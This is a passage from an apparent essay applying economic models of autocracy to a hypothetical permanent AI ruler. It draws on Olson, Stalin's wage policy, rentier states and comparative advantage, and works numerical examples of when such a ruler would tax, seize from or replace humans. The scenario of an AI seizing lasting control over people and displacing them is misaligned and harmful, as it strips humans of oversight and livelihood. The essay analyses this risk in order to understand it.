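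John Locke made much the same criticism in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Defenders of absolute monarchy pointed out that a king gives his subjects laws and judges to settle their quarrels. Locke doubted that kings did this out of love for their subjects. He argued that a man who cares about his own power and profit will stop his working animals from hurting one another, because they labour for him. The king's courts protect subjects from each other, and Locke asked what protects them from the king. He wrote that people who accept an absolute ruler for safety guard themselves against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

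Olson would answer Locke that a ruler loses its own income if it ruins all its subjects. This answer fails if the ruler can find a way to take more without making people less willing to produce.

### A tax that discourages nobody

A proportional tax like the one in the simple model discourages work because it takes a share of every extra unit people produce. A *lump-sum tax* avoids this because it is a fixed amount that a person owes whatever he does. If a farmer owes the ruler seven sacks of grain a year whether he grows eight or eighty, he keeps every sack after the seventh. A lump-sum tax has no deadweight loss, because nobody can reduce it by producing less.

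To set such a tax high, the ruler has to know what each person can produce. Suppose he does know, in the same invented economy as before, where potential output is 40√G. He demands from each person a sum that leaves just enough to live on, which comes to 40 for the whole population. Anyone who slacked would still owe the full amount and would go hungry, so people produce all they can. The ruler nets

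40√G − 40 − G

which is largest when 20/√G = 1, at G = 400. Output is 800. He takes 760 of it, spends 400 on public goods and keeps 360.

| Invented figures | Public goods | Output | Ruler's surplus | Left with the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat, proportional tax | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Autocrat, fixed sums | 400 | 800 | 360 | 40 |
| Consensual society, proportional tax | 56.25 | 225 | 0 | 168.75 |
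| Consensual society, fixed sums | 400 | 800 | 0 | 400 |

Output is eight times what it was under the ordinary autocrat, but the people have 40 instead of 50. They also work harder, since they now produce everything they can instead of half that much.

Part of the ruler's gain comes directly from the change of tax. If he still spent 25 on public goods, output would double to 200 and his surplus would rise from 25 to 135. The rest comes from spending more on public goods. He now collects all of any increase in income, so by the reciprocal rule he keeps building roads and courts until the last dollar spent adds only one dollar to income, which is also what a government devoted to its citizens would do.

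The idea that an encompassing interest protects people has a problem, because a ruler can raise his share of any new income to 100 per cent by leaving nobody else a claim on it. In a review of Olson's last book, *Power and Prosperity*, Woodruff (2001) made a related objection to the argument about ruling majorities. That argument depends on how much of a society's income the ruling group earns, and where incomes are very unequal, a small clique or even one person could earn a large enough share. So a ruler's broad stake does not mean that many people share in the benefits.

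The drop from 50 to 40 depends on the figure chosen for subsistence. If people needed 60 to live, the ruler would have to leave them 60, which is more than the ordinary autocrat allowed them. The two taxes differ more deeply when technology improves. Suppose an invention doubles potential output at every level of public spending, to 80√G. Under the proportional tax, the autocrat spends 100, and people produce 400 and keep 200, four times as much as before. Under the fixed sums, output rises to 3,200 and the ruler nets 1,560, but the people still keep 40, much as the slaves of Thompson's superintelligence would get only what kept them productive. The ordinary autocrat's subjects share in growth only because he can't take their part without losing some of his own.

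### Keeping a ruler on bad taxes

If efficient taxes help a selfish ruler more than they help his subjects, the subjects may be better off when he has only inefficient ones. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan drew this conclusion in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They asked what taxing powers people would grant a government they expected to raise all the revenue it could. Economists usually recommend broad taxes that are hard to avoid, because these change people's behaviour less. Brennan and Buchanan argued that citizens drafting a constitution for such a government should want the opposite. If the government may tax only some things, people can switch to others, which limits how much it can raise.

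In the invented example, an autocrat's subjects would vote for the proportional tax because it would leave them with 10 more, even though output would fall by 700. Nearly all of that 700 would have gone to the ruler.

Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, looked for a similar effect in real governments. In their model, taxpayers' resistance limits the government. A wasteful tax hurts people more for each dollar it raises, so they fight harder against increases. If the tax becomes less wasteful, resistance weakens, while the groups that want public money keep asking for it. Revenue and spending then rise, and taxpayers can end up worse off under the less wasteful tax.

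Across a wide range of countries from 1973 to 1990, those that relied on broad taxes with fairly flat rates had larger governments. Becker and Mulligan tried to rule out the possibility that large governments simply need better taxes. They looked at events that changed spending or revenue for other reasons, such as wars and jumps in the oil price, and concluded that the need to spend did not produce the flat taxes. NBER's *More Efficient Tax Systems Lead to Bigger Government* (1999), a summary of their work, gives the American payroll tax as an example. It began at 2 per cent in the 1930s, and by the late 1990s 21 increases had brought it to a combined 15 per cent on employers and employees. Mulligan (2005), in *Political and Economic Perspectives on Taxes' Excess Burdens*, saw some irony in the link between efficient taxes and bigger government, since many of the economists who designed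 efficient taxes favoured small government.

A larger government in a democracy is not the same as a larger theft, because much of the money returns to taxpayers as pensions and services. The study also has little direct bearing on a ruler whom nobody can vote against, because its mechanism depends on taxpayers who can push back, and the subjects of a permanent AI ruler could not. Brennan and Buchanan's remedy, a constitution that confines the ruler to inefficient taxes, would also be unavailable, since it works only if someone else is strong enough to enforce it. A ruler without rivals would choose its own taxes, limited only by its ability to find out what people can pay.

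### Worse than no ruler at all

In Moselle and Polak's *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001), rulers extort taxes for their own ends, and both output and popular welfare can be lower than under anarchy or organized banditry. In the simple model, by contrast, roving bandits take everything, so any ruler who leaves people something looks like an improvement. A predatory state may protect its people and so look like one they agreed to set up. But it supplies the public goods that raise its revenue, which are not always the ones that benefit people, and its ability to supply them can leave people poorer once taxes have adjusted. An earlier version of the paper extends the result to a long-lived king, so a lasting stake does not remove the problem.

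Another invented case shows how a useful public work can do harm. Villagers living in anarchy grow roots on scattered plots in the hills. They harvest 60, and bandits find and take 15, so the villagers keep 45. A ruler then drives out the bandits and digs a canal, and the villagers move down to the irrigated fields, where they harvest 100. The ruler can easily find and count the crops there, so he takes 60. The villagers keep 40, less than they kept in the hills, even though the canal increased the harvest.

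Moselle and Polak show that this can happen, but not how often it does. The people under Feng Yu-hsiang, the warlord from whom Olson took the idea, apparently preferred him to the bandits. But Feng knew only as much about what his peasants had as a warlord could. The more a ruler can see of what his subjects have, the less they gain from his settling down, and an AI system's greatest advantage over Feng would be in how much it could see.

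### Stalin's wages

Slave plantation owners are one example of masters with a lasting stake and few limits on what they take. Olson's *Power and Prosperity* uses another, Stalin, and explains how the Soviet state could take so much while giving people a reason to work harder.

The Soviet state owned the factories and set both wages and prices, so it could tax people implicitly. According to Woodruff, Olson's account centers on piece rates combined with high prices for basic goods. The state left a worker little more than subsistence for his ordinary output, but it taxed anything beyond that at a much lower implicit rate. Econlib gives two reasons why this made people work more. Low basic pay left them poorer, and poorer people take less leisure. Extra work also paid well compared with not working.

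In a made-up example, a worker produces 8 units in his normal hours and keeps 2. He produces another 2 in overtime and keeps 1.5. The state takes 6.5 of his 10 units, but only a quarter of what he produces in overtime. A proportional tax that raised the same amount from him would take 65 per cent of his overtime output too, and he might well go home instead of working the extra hours.

Stalin also found a way to tax able people more heavily. Olson, quoted in the Mises Review's *New Light on Socialism* (2000), explains that the state needed only to set basic pay in skilled jobs almost as low as in unskilled ones. Skilled workers then paid a far higher implicit tax, but they still took the jobs because they could keep most of what their extra work earned. Planners classified jobs, counted output and let the bonuses draw out able people, without having to know exactly how talented anyone was.

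Olson thought such a policy was morally repugnant, and practically impossible in a country where the same laws apply to everyone. Woodruff calls the second claim naive. A sales tax on food falls hardest on people who spend most of their income on food, and when he wrote, the American social security tax applied only to the first $80,000 of earnings. Taxes that fall heavily on the first part of someone's income and lightly on the rest are therefore ordinary, and Stalin's version stands out because it took so much.

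Evidence from the archives supports part of Olson's picture. Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, cite estimates that between 1928 and 1937 Stalin moved nearly 30 per cent of national output from private consumption into investment and government purchases, and that the investment rate doubled. In a later survey of archival research, *Allocation under Dictatorship* (2005), they conclude that Stalin aimed to maximize output minus consumption, which is almost what the ruler demanding fixed sums maximizes. They add that his horizon was long enough for investment to be his first use of this surplus, as long as war did not threaten. So Stalin took the long view that Olson's theory calls for, but he did so by investing in industry and keeping consumption low.

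### How much Stalin could not see

The usual reply is that no ruler can know as much as the fixed-sum example assumes. He doesn't know what people could do if they tried, and they have good reason not to tell him.

An example shows how much the people gain from this ignorance. Suppose the fixed-sum economy has 100 people, and half of them can produce five units for every three that the others can. Because the ruler cannot tell them apart, he must ask everyone for the same sum, and if he wants them all to live, he can ask only for what the weaker half can pay. His best choice is then to spend 225 on public goods. Output is 600, he nets 185 instead of 360, and the people keep 190 instead of 40. The weaker half lives at subsistence, keeping 20 in all, and the abler half keeps the other 170.

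A ruler who cannot see each person's ability may also gain by letting some people starve. If the abler half can produce three times as much as the others, demanding a sum that everyone can pay brings him only 60, while demanding what the abler half can pay and letting the rest starve nets him 205. If he could see each person's ability, he would spare the weak in this case, since he could charge them less and still profit. Better information would also remove the able people's advantage.

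Soviet history shows both effects. Planners wanted factories to produce a lot from few resources, but managers preferred the opposite, so they hid what their factories could do. Olson thought planners at first learned what factories could do from customers' and suppliers' complaints and from rival factories' bids for resources. Over time, he argued, the people below learned to cover for one another, which drastically reduced the state's income. According to Econlib, he concluded that by the late 1980s almost nothing from the state enterprises was reaching the government, and that communism collapsed mainly because its governments had run out of money.

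Woodruff objects that the record shows continuity instead of gradual decay. Ministries blocked planners under Stalin, and factories traded with each other outside the plan as much in the 1930s as in the 1980s. He blames the final collapse on Gorbachev, who destroyed the institutions that ran the planned economy. If Woodruff is right, the reply from hidden knowledge is somewhat weaker, because managers were concealing their capacities during the years when the state was taking most. Concealment reduced the take but did not stop the state from increasing it by nearly a third of national output in nine years.

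Soviet farming shows what a ruler does when he controls the tax but not the work. By forcing peasants into collective farms, Stalin gained control of the area they sowed and the share of grain they handed over but, according to Gregory and Harrison, not of the harvest. Yields collapsed while the state's share rose, the livestock died, and in 1932 and 1933 the farmers starved. Officials severely punished petty thefts of grain from the farms, in some cases with death. Historians who have worked through the archives do not think Stalin planned the famine, and they describe leaders trying afterwards to repair the effects of their own bungling. Stalin had a lasting stake in these farmers, but taking their grain still killed people whose work he needed.

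How much a ruler could take from the factories also depended partly on workers' sense of fairness. Gregory and Harrison model a Soviet worker's effort as depending on whether he thinks his pay is fair. At the fair wage he works as hard as he can. As pay falls below it, he turns up late or drunk, and at a low enough wage he stops working or rebels. A ruler who wants the largest surplus pays somewhat less than the fair wage, but paying too little reduces the surplus more than paying too much by the same amount.

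Gregory and Harrison find traces of this caution in Stalin's decisions. When productivity fell in a city, he ordered consumer goods sent there. In 1933 and 1937 the Politburo, the small committee through which he ruled, cut investment although nothing had forced it to, and they read the cuts as an effort to protect morale. Stalin also gave up the Stakhanovite movement of the 1930s, the campaign closest to Olson's bonus scheme, which paid rising rates to workers who beat their targets. Archival evidence suggests that it upset other workers' ideas of fair pay and threatened to cause inflation. Paying for extra work was therefore less efficient than Olson's account implies, since one worker's bonus could lower other workers' effort.

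Subjects could benefit greatly from having a sense of fairness. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the people in the fixed-sum economy work fully only if they keep 200 in total, and at half their ability if they keep 120. A ruler who left them 120 would lose money however careful he was. He therefore leaves them 200, spends 400 on public goods and nets 200. They have five times what subsistence requires, although he cares about their opinion only because it affects their work.

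Stalin also used force. From 1940 until his death in 1953, the law let the state send people to the Gulag, the system of prison camps, even for minor offences at work. Punishment should have let the state pay workers less for the same effort and invest more, but Gregory and Harrison doubt that it raised investment. Workers diverted effort from production to protecting themselves, by building connections and covering for each other. Fear also led to worse decisions about where to use labour and capital. Leaders treated the protective connections as disloyalty and responded with more repression. Gregory and Harrison believe that the economy did better once Stalin's successors had relaxed coercion, though they say that scholars have yet to settle whether the economic gains from coercion outweighed the losses.

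### What better surveillance would change

Most of these limits came from how little the Soviet state could monitor. It learned the workers' mood from secret police informants, eavesdropping and graffiti on factory walls. Gosplan, its planning commission, employed about 900 specialists. Officials at every level feared being overruled, so they passed even trivial matters upward. Stalin therefore had to decide far more than he wished, a problem that Gregory and Harrison call the "dictator's curse". An AI system that could run many copies of itself would be able to attend to much more.

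It might also do without human officials, a weakness of every earlier autocracy. In Debs (2010), *Economic theories of dictatorship*, a dictator cannot make every economic decision himself, but an official who governs well may become a rival. Dictators in Mughal India, the Ottoman Empire and Mobutu's Zaire dealt with this by moving officials around and giving them short, uncertain terms. This gave the officials a roving bandit's reason to plunder their posts. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects AI agents that can carry out complex tasks, including policing, on their own. A ruler served by such agents would lose less to corrupt collectors. That could help its subjects where the collectors were extorting on their own account, as in McGuire's example. It would also make it harder to hide things from the ruler, and officials who deceived the Soviet centre were often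 shielding their own factories.

Economic models of labor discipline describe more exactly how surveillance affects pay. Miller and Smith's *In the shadow of the Gulag* (2015) adapts a model in which Western workers keep working because they fear losing their jobs, replacing unemployment with prison. In this version, the threat of imprisonment lets the state pay a lower wage outside the camps.

A stripped-down version shows where surveillance comes in. Let w be the wage, e what the effort of working costs the worker, q the chance that overseers catch him if he slacks, and p the value of life in prison to him. If he works, he gets w − e. If he slacks, he gets w when they miss him and p when they don't. He works as long as

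w − e ≥ (1 − q)w + qp, which gives w ≥ p + e/q

Suppose prison is worth 10 to a worker and effort costs him 5. If overseers catch one slacker in four, the state has to pay him 30 to keep him working. If they catch every slacker, it can pay 15. After subtracting the cost of effort, he is left with 25 under poor surveillance and 10 under perfect surveillance, the same as in prison. In this simple case, the free worker is better off than the prisoner only because slackers might not be caught. The ruler could lower the wage further by making prison worse.

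Punishing innocent workers, however, raises the lowest wage that keeps people working, because honest work no longer keeps them safe. If an innocent worker is punished with chance f, that wage rises to p + e/(q − f). In the example with one slacker in four caught, punishing one innocent worker in twenty raises the wage from 30 to 35. VoxEU's *Stalin's no shirking condition* counts the random use of coercive labour laws, such as Stalin's "five per cent rule" for denunciation, among the errors that his successors saw and corrected soon after he died. An AI system that judged people accurately could keep the threat of punishment and avoid much of this cost, so some of the Soviet evidence that coercion fails may not apply to it.

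Better prediction would also let a ruler leave a smaller safety margin than Stalin did. He sometimes overpaid workers because he could not be sure how close they were to slowing down or rebelling, and underpaying them was the worse mistake. A ruler that could estimate each person's breaking point would have less reason to overpay. It might also try to shift that point by persuading people that less was fair. Stalin tried this by offering ideological rewards in place of goods, and after some early enthusiasm it led to equal wages and falling productivity. An AI system might be more persuasive than Soviet propaganda, which could also backfire, because workers who constantly heard about economic success would want more if they concluded that someone was cheating them.

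Ability is harder to measure by surveillance, because the ruler learns what people can do largely from what they have already done. Suppose a woman produces 8 units and owes 7.6, and she discovers a way to make 9. If the ruler then permanently raises her bill by one unit, she gains one unit this year and works harder for nothing every year after. She will probably keep the discovery to herself. A tax on ability that depends on past performance is partly a tax on performance, so it still has a deadweight loss. The ruler could promise never to raise her bill, but then it would have to let her keep the gain, and she would have to believe the promise.

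Constant monitoring might show that a worker was holding back something she already knew, but it would not give her a reason to learn it in the first place. If the ruler takes everything a skill earns, a young person gains nothing by learning one, and years later the ruler has less skill to tax. The ruler could make schooling compulsory, as many ordinary governments do, and test what pupils learned. Carvalho fears that competition with AI systems will lead people to invest less in skills anyway, which would add to the loss.

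The reply holds best for work whose result nobody can specify beforehand. Cameras and software could count a bricklayer's bricks more reliably than an overseer does, but nobody can tell whether an engineer has failed to have an idea that no one else has had. To get such ideas, a ruler must leave people some reward for them, and probably some freedom as well, however closely it watches them. This protects people only as far as the ruler needs their ideas, and a superintelligence would need those ideas less than Stalin needed his engineers.

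## The case that an AI ruler would have no stake in people

Thompson's superintelligence spares people because they make zinc, and Stalin needed his workers because they made steel. In both cases the ruler wants the output, so it has reason to look after people only while they are the best way to get it.

Olson's encompassing interest is a stake in output, whether or not people produce it. A ruler whose income came entirely from machines would still have a stake in everything its territory produced. It would keep order and repair the roads for the same reason Feng Yu-hsiang fought bandits, even if nobody lived in its territory.

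In McGuire and Olson's model, the autocrat limits his tax only because people produce less when he takes more. This limit doesn't apply to machines the ruler owns, because their output doesn't fall when it takes everything they make. Ownership also changes what the ruler builds. Suppose it taxes people at one half and owns its machines. By the reciprocal rule, it stops spending on people's schools and clinics when the last dollar adds two dollars to their income, but it keeps building power stations for the machines until the last dollar adds only one dollar to their output. It would not build a clinic that returned $1.80 for each dollar spent, but it would build a power station that returned $1.10.

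People also matter less to the ruler as machines bring in more of its revenue. If it ruined people so badly that they stopped working, it would lose half its revenue if they had supplied half, but only 5% if machines had supplied the other 95%.

### Rulers who live on oil

Some human rulers already have an income that their subjects do little to produce. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its income from payments for a resource such as oil, and little from taxing its people's work. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these states to predict what governments would do once AI systems could replace workers.

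Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and they can threaten the organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes work therefore gains from good schools, fair courts and reliable roads. A government that lives on oil revenue needs to invest only enough to get the oil out of the ground and to the ports. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine expect the owners of advanced AI to have even less incentive to invest in people.

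The best evidence in their essay shows that oil money makes neglect possible but not inevitable. It comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades, and each earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also compares AI-funded governments with rentier states, puts Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with one of the world's fastest falls in child mortality.

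Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Autocrats want above all to stay in power, and those who face a credible threat buy their people off with hospitals and schools. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI. The ruler would still have an incentive to neglect them, so he could buy them off and later go back to repressing them, and better surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. A ruler as secure as Yarvin's Fnargl would face no threat of revolt. Equatorial Guinea would then be the closer comparison, unless the ruler valued people for their own sake.

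Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than 300,000 dollars for each inhabitant. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found the oil, so voters decided what happened to the money. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A country under a permanent AI ruler would have no such voters. The essay's other prominent case, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weaker evidence because its 24 trillion dollars' worth of minerals are untapped and so provide no income. Decades of war are a likelier cause of its poverty.

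Oil rulers also have reasons to treat their people well that an AI ruler would lack. They need people to work the wells and guard them. And oil runs out or loses its buyers, so a far-sighted ruler has reason to educate people whom he or his heirs may one day need to tax. Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, is trying to build up other businesses for this reason. Machine labour would not run out, so even a far-sighted AI ruler would never expect to need taxpayers.

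Drago and Laine allow that incentives alone do not determine what a society will do, since cultures, governments and institutions are also strong forces. This point is strongest where people who belong to the culture still run the institutions.

### What states have needed people for

Rulers get more than money from their subjects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds soldiers, police and officials. It draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they depended on them. A state that needed skilled workers and a willing army had reason to set up schools and extend political rights.

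Dictators also depend on people to serve as their soldiers and secret police. If a government mistreats the groups it recruits soldiers from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and policemen can also refuse orders. AI systems could remove both risks by doing their work, and could help a government detect and stop unrest early. Olson's model leaves out these restraints, because his autocrat holds back only for the sake of revenue. Automation would therefore remove them along with the one he relied on.

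Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if no AI system seizes power, firms and governments that insist on human decisions lose ground to those that hand them to AI. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. People could use the state to share out the wealth that machines produce, but they would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need them for revenue. A country might come under AI rule this way without anybody having chosen it.

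Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder and a worse result. In the milder, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer through investments or government payments, but they have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the worse, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, and firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they don't understand. The comparison understates how bad the worse result is, because Olson's rancher waters his cattle so that he can sell them, while nobody would have any use for the people.

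Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion about a human elite. A feudal lord specialized in violence and couldn't grow his own food, so he needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many peasants, and he owed them obligations in return. Carvalho imagines a modern family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then cook, clean and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family no longer pays wages or sells anything, so the government has no transactions to tax, and the family has no practical reason to care whether anyone else is healthy or educated. Carvalho considers this an unlikely worst case and allows that AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom. An AI ruler would need even less from outsiders than this family does, because it wouldn't need food.

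### Comparative advantage and the price of hay

Many economists would reply that people don't have to be better than machines at anything to be worth trading with. David Ricardo's theory of *comparative advantage* holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in what they are relatively good at.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, illustrates the theory of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* before explaining why he thinks it won't protect humanity. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and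 they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

Thompson relies on this theory when he expects a superintelligence to leave zinc to people and keep its computing for work such as interstellar engineering or nanomachine design.

But an hour of computing is valuable only while computing is scarce. A ruler that can keep building computers will do so until another hour of computing is worth no more than the cost of building and powering the computers that provide it. After that, people's zinc saves the ruler only that cost, which may be very small.

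Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic of comparative advantage leaves out the cost of keeping workers alive. Horses also needed upkeep, and their owners sent them to the glue factory when cars arrived. In an invented example, a horse eats 5 a day in hay and hauls loads that would otherwise cost 10 a day to move, so its owner gains 5 a day by keeping it. Trucks then cut the cost of moving those loads to 3 a day. The horse still has a comparative advantage in hauling some kind of load, but its owner now loses 2 a day by feeding it. If other people also want the pasture, hay gets more expensive and the owner loses more.

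Comparative advantage implies that there is some task at which people are least inferior to machines, but the pay for that task may not buy enough food, because producing food takes land and energy that machines could also use. A comment under *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, an essay that takes the opposite side, makes this objection.

An example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* can be extended to show what a ruler would gain by taking from people instead of trading with them. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI system uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, he gets both for the energy he would have used to make one. The AI system gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20, so it saves 10 joules. If it could take the person's 10,000 joules, however, it would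 gain a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos. Ricardo's theory shows that trading is better for both than leaving each other alone, but it does not cover a party strong enough to take what the other has.

Yudkowsky's historical parallel is the European settlement of America. Settlers traded extensively with Native Americans, in furs for instance, but the land could be worth more to the settlers than anything its inhabitants would sell them, and they took it despite the trade. Carvalho applies the point to his elite, who might see no reason for most people to exist once machines could supply the same services with less energy.

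*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* gives three reasons why AI might not replace people the way engines replaced horses. Engines could do almost everything horses did, whereas people and AI systems are good at different things. People can also become more productive by using new tools and machines, which horses couldn't do. Finally, people will own the AI systems and spend some of the profits on things that other people make.

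The last of these reasons fails under an AI ruler, because the ruler would own the machines or could seize them. People could still learn to use new tools, but the ruler would let them have the tools only if a person with a tool brought in more than a machine using the same materials. So the case that the ruler would have a stake in people rests mainly on how imperfectly machines turn out to substitute for them.

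### Adding replacement to the ruler's options

Replacement gives Thompson's monopolist a fourth option, and his method of comparing payoffs shows when it would choose it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that taxing people brings the ruler 50 in each period. If it cleared them off their land and used the land and energy for machines, it would get 60 in each period, starting at once. Clearing the land and building the machines costs 200, paid once. With a discount factor of δ, taxing for ever is worth

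50/(1 − δ)

and replacing people is worth

60/(1 − δ) − 200

Replacement is worth more if the extra 10 a period is worth more than the cost, that is, if

10/(1 − δ) > 200, which gives δ > 0.95

A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 500 from taxing its subjects and 400 from replacing them, so it keeps them. With a discount factor of 0.99, taxing is worth 5,000 and replacement 5,800, so it replaces them. Replacement is like an investment of 200 that earns an extra 10 a year forever, a return of 5 per cent, which only a patient enough ruler would accept.

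Patience therefore makes a ruler less likely to confiscate everything but more likely to replace people. If the ruler could also seize everything at once for 120 and then get 10 in each later period, Thompson's condition on patience implies that it would do so when its discount factor is below 0.64. It would tax people when its discount factor is between 0.64 and 0.95, and replace them when it is above 0.95. If a digital ruler is as patient as Thompson expects, the danger is replacement rather than confiscation.

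The range in which people are safe is narrower still, because a ruler about to replace its subjects has no reason to leave them anything in the meantime. Olson's ruler with a short tenure likewise seizes the mill that he won't be there to tax. In the example, the AI could seize all 120 first and convert the land one period later, which beats taxing at any discount factor above about 0.92.

The threshold varies widely with the figures used. If M is the machines' yield per period, T is the tax and C is the cost of conversion, replacing people beats taxing them when δ > 1 − (M − T)/C. The table keeps the tax at 50 and leaves out the extra gain from seizing people's property first.

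| Yield from machines each period (M) | Cost of conversion (C) | Discount factor above which replacement beats taxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | any | never |
| 52 | 200 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 200 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

As machines improve and become cheaper to build, a ruler moves down this table. In the last row, the level of patience at which the ruler replaces people is below 0.64, the level at which it would otherwise switch from stealing from them to taxing them. A ruler too impatient to replace people therefore steals from them, and no ruler taxes them.

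People can lose out in this comparison even if they are more productive than the machines. If they produce 80 on their land each period and need 30 of it to live, the ruler can take at most 50, period after period. Machines that produced only 60 after covering their own power and repairs would still bring it more.

For the same reason, anything that lets the ruler take more from people makes it less likely to replace them, though it also leaves them poorer. If close surveillance and well-targeted taxes raised its yield from 50 to 58, the threshold for replacement would rise from 0.95 to 0.99. But the ruler has to leave people enough to live on, and no comparable limit applies to what machines might yield.

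A ruler need not replace people everywhere at once. It would convert the land where machines gained it most, perhaps sunny plains near ports, and might go on taxing people in the hills, where conversion cost more than it brought in. It might neglect people who produced nothing worth taxing, as in Equatorial Guinea, but it would take their homes only if it wanted the land, sunlight or materials around them.

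A very wealthy ruler could spare people at little loss to itself, but it would have a reason to accept even a small loss only if it cared at least a little about them. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a ruler with the whole solar system to draw on would give up very little by leaving it alone. Yudkowsky argues that this isn't enough, because a man with 170 billion dollars doesn't hand over 77 dollars, the same fraction of his wealth, for something he has no interest in. The example of a ruler choosing between taxing people and replacing them supports him. If that ruler had another 10,000 a period from elsewhere, it would get that income either way, so the threshold would still be 0.95.

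### How far people's work is still needed

The example shows what would follow if machines became good and cheap enough, but governments still depend mostly on people for their income. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national income in the United States for over a century. Carvalho cites research that puts the workers' share at its lowest since the Great Depression, which is a real decline but still leaves the share far from zero.

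Government revenue measures a ruler's stake more directly. On average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes brought in 11.5 per cent of state revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when AI companies supply as large a share of a government's revenue as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia. In March 2026, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* still treated that shift as something to prepare for, and urged governments to tax AI use before they lost their reason to care about citizens.

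Wages are a less reliable warning. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over one task after another. Wages rise at first, because the remaining human tasks limit production, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. On such a path, people could be earning more than ever shortly before their work lost its value. Studies finding that AI makes workers more productive, such as those Carvalho cites on customer support, medical diagnosis and programming, are equally consistent with this path and with a future in which people's work stays valuable.

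Experts disagree widely about when machines will outperform people at every possible task. Thompson cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, whose combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A permanent ruler would presumably still be in power in 2047, so for its subjects the timing matters less than whether it happens at all.

Carvalho worries that competition from machines will make people less skilled. Arguments from comparative advantage take people's abilities as given, but people who expect to lose to a machine may stop learning. If a system beats 85 per cent of programmers today and many teenagers therefore decide not to take up programming, the same system might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without having improved. Those who do learn would have fewer skilled colleagues and teachers to learn from, and people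 who let machines do their routine technical work might never acquire the judgment that such work builds. Carvalho has no direct evidence that this will happen on a large scale, and his precedents, such as the loss of literacy in Europe after the fall of Rome, involved much more than competition from a new technology.

The game of Go offers some evidence against him, because it shows that people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players studied the moves of AI systems and changed how they played, and in 2023 a human player beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. Still, Lee retired, saying that even the best human player would face an opponent nobody could defeat.

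For now, people have a firmer advantage in physical work. AI has improved fastest at work done on computers, and a ruler that could plan a mine but not dig it would need miners. But people would be useful only until they had built machines to replace them, so this advantage would not last under a permanent ruler.

Customers want a person to do some jobs, and most parents would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine argue that this preference isn't enough to protect teaching jobs, because somebody has to pay the teachers. A government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them. Under an AI ruler, the demand for human teachers, nurses and musicians would come from people whose income depended on the ruler's decisions. They could keep working for one another if the ruler left them land and materials to live on, but their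 work would give it a reason to spare them only if it could use some of that work itself.

People already exist, which gives them an advantage over machines that have yet to be built. They feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and their bodies use little power. Yudkowsky puts it at about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for all of humanity, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing their food takes far more sunlight than that. But a ruler that taxes people uses workers it already has, while one that replaces them must first spend resources on conversion. In the table, that initial outlay keeps the threshold high when the machines are only slightly better.

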